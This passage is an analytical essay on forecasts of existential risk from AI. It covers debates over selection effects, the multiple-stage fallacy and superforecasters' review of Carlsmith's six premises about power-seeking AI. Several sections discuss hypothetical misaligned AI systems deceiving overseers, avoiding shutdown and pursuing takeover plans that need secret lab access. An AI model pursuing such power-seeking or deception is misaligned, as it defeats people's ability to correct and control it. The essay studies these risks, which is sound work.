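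Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, agreed that there is social pressure in the community but thought the rest of society exerts more in the opposite direction. The idea that AI will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and he needed time, concrete scenarios and people to talk to before he could weigh it properly. He had heard conflicting accounts of CFAR. The cofounder's description struck him as a realistic way for such a group to go wrong, but neither of the two workshops he had attended, in 2013 and 2018, had seemed dishonest to him.

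### Bensinger's case against the selection argument

Bensinger also disputed the selection argument itself. He thinks selection effects are real but minor here, partly because effective altruists and rationalists search for flaws in their own arguments more than religious apologists do. His main reason is that people have debated AI risk for decades. Even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because few large considerations can still be undiscovered. In the earlier example, he would expect people to have found most of the ten counterarguments by now.

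He concedes, however, that while people may have put more effort into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, the effort was shallower, of the kind that goes into winning a casual dispute or writing a newspaper column. This is close to Sempere's complaint. Many quick objections do not show what a few skeptics could have produced in ten years of full-time work, so the debate's long history is less reassuring than it sounds.

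Bensinger also thinks that people can examine the arguments for themselves. Every widespread claim is subject to some selection, and usually this means only that a person must look a little longer for the other side. There would also be many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were good and people had passed them on for that reason. This reply is sound when an argument is clear enough to check. It is weaker for the loose inferences that Trammell describes, because each person's judgment of those includes a lot of error, and nobody can check a counterargument that no one has made.

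He then went through the incentives of various groups:

- Academics gain by sounding respectable, and mostly by ignoring the subject, because it is hard to publish on it in leading journals.
- Journalists gain from sensational stories of both kinds, though he guesses that alarming ones have the edge.
- The technology enthusiasts from whom MIRI emerged rewarded optimism about progress and dislike of regulation.
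- In EA around 2010, talk of AI killing everyone sounded like crankery. By 2023 the comfortable position there was a medium-sized probability, high enough to match the funders' concern but lower than MIRI's.
- Machine learning researchers have reason to deny that their field is dangerous, or not to discuss the matter. He considers this the most important effect, because they far outnumber people who work on AI risk and are the experts to whom outsiders would naturally defer.

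Overall, he expects incentives to produce somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it, at least among intellectuals. The list does show that the filter Sempere describes is one of several. But an incentive to ignore a subject does not lead anyone to develop counterarguments. Thousands of researchers who never write about AI risk may influence what the public believes, yet they leave the written debate to people who care about the subject, most of whom are worried.

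Bensinger offers MIRI's own history as a counterexample. MIRI began with the goal of reaching AGI as quickly as possible. Within its first few years, Yudkowsky questioned his assumption that AGI would go well by default and decided that it was dangerous. Peter Thiel, MIRI's first large donor, had liked its optimism about technology and stopped giving when he found MIRI too gloomy. This is good evidence that MIRI's founders did not adopt their view for money. It is weaker evidence about people who joined after MIRI became known for pessimism, since they were more likely to be pessimists already.

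His last objection is that an accusation of filtering can become impossible to answer. If worried people give more arguments for doom than for hope, a critic can accuse them of hiding the reasons for hope. If they give equal numbers of each, the critic can conclude that they don't really believe the risk is high. Bensinger pointed out that he had published a list of reasons to worry less. Another commenter replied that one such post mattered little compared with everything else he and MIRI had written. Bensinger answered that counting posts proves nothing without an explanation of why the writers would be biased. He is right, because people who think the risk is very high will naturally write mostly about why, so an honest writer and a propagandist could produce the same ratio.

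### Sempere's answers and the size of the discount

Sempere replied that he was not accusing anyone of hiding arguments. Medieval thinkers produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and the problem may lie in the community as a whole even if every member is honest. This is a good answer to the charge that he suspects bad faith, although his remarks about CFAR had invited that reading. It also means that Bensinger's list of hopeful considerations, however sincere, does not settle the matter, because he is one of the people who stayed in the community.

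Sempere said that experiments, mathematical proof and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but that vague arguments would count for much less. He can also see which ideas best predict progress in AI, try the latest systems himself, and listen to people he trusts for independent reasons. He admits in the post that he may have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments about AI, which would be a real loss if those arguments are sound. But his skepticism is falsifiable as long as he acts on these other sources.

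In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere also invited users of the discussion site the Motte to tell him that he was "the crazy one". The longest reply came from someone who thought aligning neural networks was probably impossible. Sempere thanked the commenter but complained that the reply stated many beliefs without the reasons for them, a pattern he had noticed in other discussions. The commenter, who had been close to the site's length limit, then argued that developers can train a network to behave well without knowing why it does so, and that the reasons for its behavior matter a great deal once it faces a new situation. The exchange supports both sides a little, because the person who bothered to write at length was worried about AI, but he did have reasons when asked.

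An employee of 80,000 Hours, an EA organization that gives career advice, commented that people like them had already allowed for such problems. The commenter finds the arguments of well-informed, worried people persuasive, and so starts with a probability lower than those people's but still middling. Concerns like Sempere's then bring the commenter's estimate down to near 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI this century. The commenter worried that deferring "at a discount" might reward exaggeration, since speakers who expect the discount can give a higher number to offset it. The post gives someone who reasons this way no reason to lower their estimate further, because they would be counting the same concerns twice.

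Another commenter asked why so many people settle on 5% when the uncertainty seems to span several orders of magnitude. He suspected that 5% often means only that someone cannot rule out catastrophe, and he saw no reason to prefer it to 0.1%. The selection argument cannot settle this, because it implies that the estimates of people who stayed in the debate are probably higher than a random group's would be after hearing all the arguments, but doesn't show by how much.

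An estimate can remain high even after a severe discount for shared errors. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% meets twenty equally capable people who all say 80%, and her errors are unrelated to theirs. If the twenty were also independent of each other, averaging all the estimates would take her to about 77%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the twenty count as only 1.2 independent people, but she should still move to about 49%. She can go lower if she thinks selection has pushed their estimates upward, but then she needs some idea of how strong it was.

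The argument therefore justifies giving less weight to agreement among worried people, and to their feeling that they have answered every objection. It also supports Sempere's refusal to adopt an estimate of 80% merely because others hold it, but not his stronger claim that such estimates are probably wrong whoever holds them. Bensinger was right to object that some people might have better evidence than Sempere had seen. A low probability needs other support, such as a reference class or a direct assessment of the arguments. Sempere's own estimate of 10% is far above the superforecasters' figures, even though he thinks the selection argument is powerful.

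## The objection to long chains of argument, and the reply that doom has many routes

Sempere also doubts the case for AI risk itself. He thinks the argument needs several things to happen in a row, and that its concepts may not fit the AI systems people end up building. Critics reply that he has this backwards, because humanity survives only if many things go right.

An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's six premises make catastrophe conjunctive. Someone who lists six things that humanity must get right makes it disjunctive, since any one failure would cause it. If each item has a 50% chance and the items are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6% when all six must happen and 98.4% when one is enough.

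### A neat argument with a hidden flaw

Breaking the question into a few steps, as Carlsmith does, tends to give lower estimates of AI risk. Sempere sees two possible reasons. This method may bias the answer downward, or an AI catastrophe may really require several steps, some of which people overlook when they don't break the question down. He gives both explanations some weight, but on the whole he thinks the steps are real. For example, he counts a great AI catastrophe and human extinction as separate steps, because a catastrophe could leave survivors.

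Sempere uses the land value tax, which some reformers want to be the government's only source of revenue, to show how a chain of reasoning can go wrong. Most taxes distort people's decisions, as when an income tax makes extra work less attractive. But the supply of land is fixed, and the owner can't change what the bare site is worth, so a tax on that worth should distort nothing. This reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but someone has to value the site separately from its buildings, and errors there could bring the distortion back. Sempere also cites an objection from the economist David Friedman. As Sempere understands it, the tax rewards each person for the difference their own improvements make, whereas an efficient scheme would divide the credit among everyone who jointly raised the value, which is much harder to calculate.

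No step of the tax argument is plainly false, but the idea of site value seems precise only until someone has to apply it. Sempere thinks this problem is severe for forecasts ten or thirty years ahead. The example supports caution, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is badly wrong. Even if the argument has both flaws, a land tax might distort less than an income tax, and a flawed argument for AI risk might still point to a serious risk.

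He has a similar worry about arguments that assume unlimited intelligence. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous and that AI will probably pass human ability and keep improving. It follows that AI becomes dangerous at some point, but not that the next systems, or even the first ones to match people, will pose the same dangers as the extreme case. Those dangers might first appear in weaker forms. AI might also change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did while people adapt to it, as they adapted to electricity and the internet. A commenter on his post quoted Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, who suspects that people who discuss AI risk treat any nonzero force as if it were unlimited, though she allowed that this might be unfair.

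Bensinger asked what would happen during the milder period to prevent the later danger. Weaker systems would give humanity more time, but someone would still have to use that time to make the stronger ones safe. This is a good answer to the question of whether AI ever causes a catastrophe, but it is less effective against a forecast for 2070, since a delay of a few decades could move the danger past that date.

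### Old concepts and deep learning

Many of the arguments Sempere absorbed came from people who imagined AI before deep learning (training large neural networks on data) became the main way to build it. Some had in mind AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that predicts its surroundings and picks the best action. Others pictured a far stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. Sempere finds these pictures useful for thinking of what might go wrong, but they don't show that it will. He expects some of the old worries to apply to neural networks, but he isn't sure which. The ones he is unsure about include alien values, a desire for world domination, skilled long-term deception and self-improvement. This uncertainty lowers his estimate of the risk.

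Bensinger thinks deep learning raises the risk. Developers adjust a network until it performs well, which gives them little control over how it reasons inside. In his view humanity had three pieces of bad luck:

- AI techniques began to work well early, which left less time to learn how to align them.
- They worked without anyone gaining much insight into how reasoning works, so the progress did not help with alignment.
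- The resulting systems are more opaque than most earlier kinds of AI.

Sempere asked what he was comparing deep learning with. The older fear was of a "seed AI", a program that improves itself to pursue a goal its designers wrote into it. Nobody knows how to write such a goal safely, so a network that does the kinds of things its training rewarded seems less dangerous. Sempere thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was much safer than a seed AI with the same abilities would have been. Bensinger replied that GPT-3 was not an AGI. He said the fair comparison is between an AGI built by deep learning and one built another way.

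Bensinger is right about GPT-3, but he and Sempere also start from different baselines. Sempere compares deep learning with the machine people had feared, while Bensinger compares it with the better-understood AI that MIRI had expected around 2010. A neural network could be safer than a seed AI with a badly written goal and still be more dangerous than a system its builders understand. The shift to deep learning therefore doesn't show whether the total risk rose or fell, but it does weaken any argument that depends on the AI having an explicit goal and maximizing it. Carlsmith's argument assumes only systems that plan and that understand how power would help their plans. Even so, he told a reviewer that picturing AI as a rational maximizer might be misguided altogether, and that similar assumptions had probably crept into his report.

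### Putting a number on model error

Sempere suggested that Samotsvety should forecast such doubts separately. Its members would note the probability a model gives, then ask whether the model is roughly correct, whether its concepts can support a chain of inferences, and whether its unstated assumptions will hold. Finally, they would estimate the risk if the model is wrong.

Suppose again that a model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, and that a forecaster gives each of the three questions an 80% chance of a favorable answer, assuming the earlier answers were favorable too. Together these imply about 50% trust in the model. With a fallback figure of 5%, the adjustment for model error gives

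0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

The procedure also multiplies a chain of steps. A forecaster who thought of ten ways the model could fail, and gave it an 80% chance of avoiding each, would have only 11% confidence in it. Anyone who lists enough doubts can dismiss almost any model this way, and critics make the same complaint about dividing the path to catastrophe into stages.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

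In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages Trump needed to pass and given him about a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and his chance of the nomination was 74% on prediction markets, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the last two stages.

Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, uses this forecast as his main example of three errors:

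- The forecaster doesn't properly assume, at each stage, that all the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know the rule find it hard to imagine how far a run of surprises would change their minds.
- The forecaster treats a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. A later wiki entry, also called *multiple stage fallacy*, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.
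- People prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. To reproduce the market's 74%, a forecaster needed something like 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident.

Trump's victory alone does not show that 2% was unreasonable, because events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, since by then everyone knew that he had passed the first four stages. But this is only one election, and Yudkowsky concludes from it and similar cases that nobody should reason in stages. The wiki entry more cautiously calls the fallacy "purported".

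Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman pointed out in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other promising route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating the probability how high it must be for him to sign up. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's figures to illustrate the difficulty. They gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the commenter argued, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later obstacles smaller too.

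Kaufman defended the method more generally by pointing to businesses that estimate what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase. He thought this worked much better than guessing the final share directly. But businesses have data for every step, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have almost none.

A forecaster made a stronger defense in the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), saying that good forecasters often break questions into steps, but that they could not remember using more than four. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as an angry exchange between countries leading to war. Writing out the steps in between usually lowers the estimate and makes it more accurate, so a lower answer is not by itself a sign of bias. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method gives systematically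 low answers, but with a stated confidence of only 75%. Nobody in these exchanges had a large set of forecasts made this way to check against what happened.

### Six premises in two possible worlds

The most important mathematical point in the dispute is the correlation between premises. If six premises each have a 50% chance of being true and are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

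Now suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, companies and governments handle powerful technology badly, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true. In the other they handle it well, and each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world is real still gives each premise 50%, but the chance that all six hold is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

This is about 17 times the first answer. Multiplication still works if the forecaster uses the right figures, because the rule for joint probabilities is exact:

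P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Once a premise turns out to be true, the badly run world becomes more likely, and so do the remaining premises.

| Premise | Chance on its own | Chance if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 29.5% |
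| 6 | 50% | 90% | 26.6% |

A forecaster can condition each premise on the earlier ones and still adjust too little. Someone who raises the probabilities of the later premises only to 65% gets an overall probability of 5.8% instead of 27%. Carlsmith did assign each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, so his critics have to show that he adjusted too little or left out important routes to catastrophe.

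### Carlsmith's 5% and its critics

Nate Soares, who worked at MIRI, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that Carlsmith had adjusted too little. Soares pointed out that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a final probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the argument's multi-step format.

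The format doesn't always give a low answer, however. Soares's quick figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Lifland's figures for 2070 multiply to 30%. Carlsmith had predicted something like this, since he doubted that many people who rejected his total would accept his figure for each premise and object only to multiplying them.

There is still some sign that estimates made premise by premise come out low. When Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version, he got 77%, and he thought even that was too low. Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Part of each gap may come from catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as the accidental release of a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Superforecasters who later reviewed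 the premises also gave totals that differed from their direct answers.

Soares suggested that if the future follows the first steps of someone's scenario, whatever led that person to predict them probably applies to the later steps too. Carlsmith agreed and named some possible common causes, including very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in society and Yudkowsky being right about most things. He had also begun to think he had underestimated the correlation between a trillion dollars of damage and a complete loss of human control. But he saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AGI arrives, so he did not expect all the premises to be correlated.

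Carlsmith's main answer was that some claims really are conjunctive, and that refusing to break them up hides this. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterward get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be a mistake to judge that prediction as a whole without considering its parts. The skill lies in splitting an argument into claims that are really distinct and making any common cause its own premise. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives in time, that aligning it is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also doubted that catastrophes outside his six premises made up more than half of the risk.

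Another commenter on the draft called the argument "a brittle and conjunctive thing", and added that most events described in such detail never happen. The same commenter conceded that staged estimates go badly wrong when people are competently trying to bring something about, because their effort makes every stage more likely. That describes Trump's campaign well but AI catastrophe only in part, since nobody is trying to cause a catastrophe at the start. Once a capable AI is seeking power, though, its ability could get it through all of the last few stages, where correlation between stages matters most.

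### What survival requires

Soares also thought that Carlsmith should have treated survival, not catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone trying to look uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own figures. He argued that an estimate should make sense of both what must happen for a catastrophe and what must happen to avoid one.

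Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, roughly twice the original 22.5%.

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), gave a longer list the next year in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that we can avoid it only if the world gives a careful organization enough time, researchers foresee and solve every lethal technical problem, and the organization recognizes real solutions and keeps its technology from leaking. Counting the details under these three headings, the list has about fifteen conditions. He called it a toy model and noted that a very good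 technical solution might make some of the other conditions unnecessary.

He also raised the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, because a society that can meet one can probably meet others. But he thought the response to COVID-19 had shown that the world is incompetent, and that a general lack of competence would make it fail many of the conditions together. In the two-world example, fifteen independent conditions at 50% each would give humanity about one chance in 33,000, while the correlated version gives about 10%. The length of the list therefore matters much less than how competent humanity will be. Soares said that if he was wrong about humanity's competence, his whole argument could fail.

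One commenter on Sempere's post complained that Soares mostly stated what he believed must happen, with too little support, and suggested that the US Department of Defense would respond to dangerous AI more competently than the government had responded to COVID-19. Another critic, titotal, pointed out that Soares had not listed the crucial assumption that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger answered that human reasoning is weak compared with what is possible. In Go, AI went from its first win over a professional to being unbeatable in about a year.

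MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the related argument that AI has many possible advantages in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical skill, and that any one of them could be enough to outperform people. This is a real disjunction, but it supports only one step in the argument for doom, that AI could surpass people at science and engineering. Such an AI would still need materials, equipment and a way to stop people from shutting it down.

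Lifland had a different complaint, comparing Carlsmith's framing to playing a board game by avoiding defeat without planning how to win. He wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a stable position in which nobody is likely to deploy a dangerous system. Such a position might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safer AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a large program of alignment research. He thought Carlsmith's premises led people to imagine only one or a few systems and forget how many developers might each deploy a dangerous one. To take invented numbers, if 50 developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%.

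Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity can reach a state where no one deploys such systems. But he thought that forecasting whether the future will be good would bring in too many other issues, including deliberate misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland replied that even forecasting only obvious catastrophes requires specifying which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. This seems right, since avoiding catastrophe until 2070 means that no developer can cause one in any year before then. But in the example of 50 developers, the risk would be lower than 64% if the developers shared safety methods or stopped after the first serious accident.

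### Many routes with a common obstacle

Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, just as listing many stages can shrink it. The forecaster who defended breaking questions down also warned that when several routes each seem fairly plausible, the outcome can feel almost certain.

If an AI has ten independent plans for taking over, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But suppose all ten need secret access to a laboratory, which the AI has a 10% chance of getting, and each plan then works half the time. Each plan still has a 5% chance, but the total is only about 10%, and more plans of the same kind would hardly raise it. A commenter on Sempere's post made this point without the numbers. Takeover plans may share obstacles such as access to materials, detection by people and dependence on electricity, and people also have many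 ways to defend themselves.

According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, an event usually seems more likely when its description spells out particular cases than when it leaves them implicit. Kaufman gives an example of the inconsistency this can produce. If someone puts the chance of war at 50%, of war with Russia at 50% and of war with China at 50%, the figures are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate included so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

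His mistake shows that the two errors are closely related. Each stage on the way to catastrophe is also a chance to avoid it, so listing more stages can make survival seem too likely, for the same reason that listing more takeover plans can make doom seem too likely.

### Persuasive arguments and settled questions

Sempere felt pressure from people around him to accept that Soares's reply had discredited conjunctive reasoning about AI. Bensinger agreed that this would be a mistake. He finds Soares's case for a disjunctive view compelling, and he thinks multiplying the probabilities of stages is unreliable unless there is strong reason to believe an outcome is conjunctive. But he denied that Soares had proved the point beyond reasonable disagreement, or that people should assume AI risk is disjunctive without looking at the structure of the problem.

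That leaves room to give each view some probability, as Sempere wanted to do. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that Carlsmith's 5% is right and that an unbiased breakdown would have given 30%, the combined estimate is 17.5%. The result depends on how well each breakdown fits the world and on how much the forecaster trusts multi-step theories. Skeptics and the worried differed on the second point in FRI's later collaboration.

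Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that a low total can result from multiplying conditional probabilities that were set too cautiously, and that Carlsmith's total should be checked against what survival would require. They have not shown how much too low his total is. Sempere and Carlsmith have good reason to insist that some steps are real requirements and that a list of dangers does not make catastrophe the default. But uncertainty about the concepts does not lead to an estimate as low as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Anyone defending an estimate that low has to say which steps are very unlikely, and why.

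## Superforecasters review Joe Carlsmith's six premises

Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. As Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, their final median for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, compared with his original 5%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three.

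### How the project worked

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith published every forecaster's figures, although most were well below his.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first worked alone, and by September 2022 each had given probabilities for the premises and written a review. They completed nearly the same survey as the researchers and philosophers who had reviewed Carlsmith's draft earlier, according to his page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and others added forecasts. In May 2023 it reopened the questions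 for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest answers. New people had joined, so the changes between the two rounds may partly reflect their forecasts as well as the effect of discussion.

Each premise in the table assumes that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
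| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall probability they gave | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

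### Dangerous systems, contained failures

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their low total therefore comes from the last three premises, not from doubting that powerful AI will arrive or expecting alignment to be easy.

After the fourth premise, the cumulative probabilities are similar, at 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. After the fifth, they differ by a factor of about ten, at 0.5% and 5.4%. On the superforecasters' figures, people would contain 19 out of 20 trillion-dollar failures, at least until 2070.

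The deadline may explain part of this. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. On these figures, if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 70% chance that it arrives after 2043. A misaligned system that appeared in the 2060s would have only a few years to do its damage and take over before the deadline.

Earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's draft gave other reasons to expect containment. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fifth premise 20%. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected many separate actors to hold power and to have computer security, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. One reviewer compared a misaligned AI to Amazon, which society mostly keeps in check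 despite its great power and differing objectives. The reviewer noted the obvious reply that an advanced AI might be much smarter than everyone else.

The fifth premise requires that AI permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it a probability of only 0.5%, because he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. This objection differs from Aschenbrenner's, since humanity might lose control for a time and then recover it.

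An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave the fourth premise 10%, expecting small failures to serve as warnings and people to fix the problem before it grew. But the engineer gave the fifth premise 90%. These figures are consistent if the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise would mean that the warnings had already failed. A forecaster who gives both premises a low probability because of the same safeguards counts those safeguards twice. The superforecasters' 25% and 5% could contain this mistake, but they could also be right if it would take a disaster of that size to frighten governments into acting.

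The earlier reviewers, who also examined the argument premise by premise, were generally less confident about containment than the superforecasters. The eleven who answered both questions had medians of 65% for the fourth premise and 50% for the fifth, close to Carlsmith's own figures. Several of them worked on AI risk, so the difference could reflect the selection effect that Sempere describes or greater knowledge of how AI systems fail.

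The superforecasters also disagreed sharply among themselves. Working alone, one of the AI experts was certain of the third premise, that safe systems would be much harder to build, but gave a 0.001% chance to the fourth, that a disaster would follow. One of the non-experts gave both premises 100%.

### Whether losing control forever is a catastrophe

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He had thought this almost certain, but the superforecasters' final median was 40%.

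Hardly anyone gave an answer near 40% in the first round. Nine people gave 95% or more, and seven gave 20% or less. Another person wrote that the answer was below 0.5%, or perhaps 5%. A median that falls between the high and low groups represents neither. The split partly followed expertise. Six of the ten AI experts gave 20% or less, and seven of the eleven non-experts gave at least 95%, though with groups this small the pattern may be due to chance.

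People who expect the same future can still disagree about this premise. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, because the AI systems that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher who reviewed the draft, gave it 80% and thought that in some of these cases humans should have handed power to the AI systems anyway. Someone with views like these could expect a takeover and still give the premise a low probability.

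Some of the very low answers look more like misreadings. One superforecaster gave the premise 0.1%, which would imply near certainty that humanity's permanent loss of power would leave its prospects largely intact. This person seems more likely to have estimated the chance of the whole chain of events, or of the catastrophe happening at all, instead of assuming the disempowerment as the question required. Carlsmith suspected a similar misinterpretation when an earlier reviewer gave the premise less than 0.1%.

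Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. That is reasonable, since skill at predicting elections and wars isn't evidence of skill at judging what a good future would be. But the premise has little effect on the overall disagreement. Raising the superforecasters' 40% for it to 95% would increase the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Keeping the 40% but using Carlsmith's figure for the fifth premise would increase the product to 1.7%.

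### How the totals disagree

The superforecasters' final answers appear to contradict each other. In Carlsmith's argument, an existential catastrophe requires all six premises, so it cannot be more likely than the first five together. The medians for those five multiply to about 0.5%, yet the median overall probability was 1%, and no single person could consistently hold both views.

However, a group's medians can look inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises. One gives them 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives both 20%. Multiplying each person's numbers gives totals of 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The 0.2% is therefore not a corrected version of the 1%.

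In the first round, the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median total of 0.3%. By May 2023, the median total had risen to 1%, while the product of the medians had fallen to 0.2%. Discussion therefore appears to have made the superforecasters more worried if measured by the median total, but less worried if measured by the product.

Individual totals in the first round ranged from zero to 15%, and the lowest nonzero figure was 0.000002%. Five people, about a quarter of the original group, gave 5% or more, which made them at least as worried as Carlsmith had been in 2021. One reviewer gave a total of "20% or around 0%". Carlsmith received another reviewer's answers as 0.01% on several questions, but he thought the written review supported different answers, such as "Less than .5%", and changed the public figures after discussing them with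 Good Judgment.

### The extra questions about AGI

Good Judgment also asked about AGI directly. The final medians were:

- a 12% chance that AGI exists by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100
- a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI

The 6% is much higher than the 1%, but it is conditional on AGI arriving and covers another 130 years. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%. If one person held all these views, roughly 1.4 percentage points of that risk would have to come after 2070 or from routes outside Carlsmith's six premises. Both are plausible, so the estimates can be reconciled. It would be misleading, though, to cite the 1% as the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI without giving its date.

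The 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with the 80% for APS systems by the same year. APS systems need to excel at only some tasks, and the premise requires only that they be feasible, so they could come first. If AGI would also count as an APS system, the two figures imply that even if APS systems are feasible by 2070, there is a 50% chance that AGI won't exist by then. Carlsmith accepts that the different definitions make this possible, but he questions whether they justify so large a gap. The forecasters may have pictured something modest when the survey described APS systems and something far more impressive when it asked about AGI. If so, that might also help explain why they thought APS systems would do so little damage.

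The superforecasters' 6% is about a sixth of the 38% chance Samotsvety gave to an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, although Samotsvety's question may have covered more kinds of AI catastrophe. The two groups were much closer on whether AGI will arrive by 2100, at 60% and 73%, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after AGI arrives.

Superforecasters' answers about timing have since changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster later gave an 80% chance that most members of an expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 12% by 2043 in the Good Judgment project. The two questions differ, because the newer one defines AGI as AI that can do at least 90% of the useful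 non-physical tasks in mostly non-physical jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Still, the original 6% and 1% rest partly on expectations about timing that superforecasters may no longer hold.

### A test of the multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's critics had argued that dividing the question into six premises lowers the final estimate. The superforecasters' survey therefore included a question that the earlier reviewers had not received. It asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating the probability of the same catastrophe directly, and if so, in which direction.

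The forecasts themselves offer a partial test. In the first round, thirteen of the 21 gave a total that roughly matches the product of their own six figures. Most of them probably multiplied, in which case their totals cannot show whether the format had biased them. Four gave a numerical total that clearly departs from the product:

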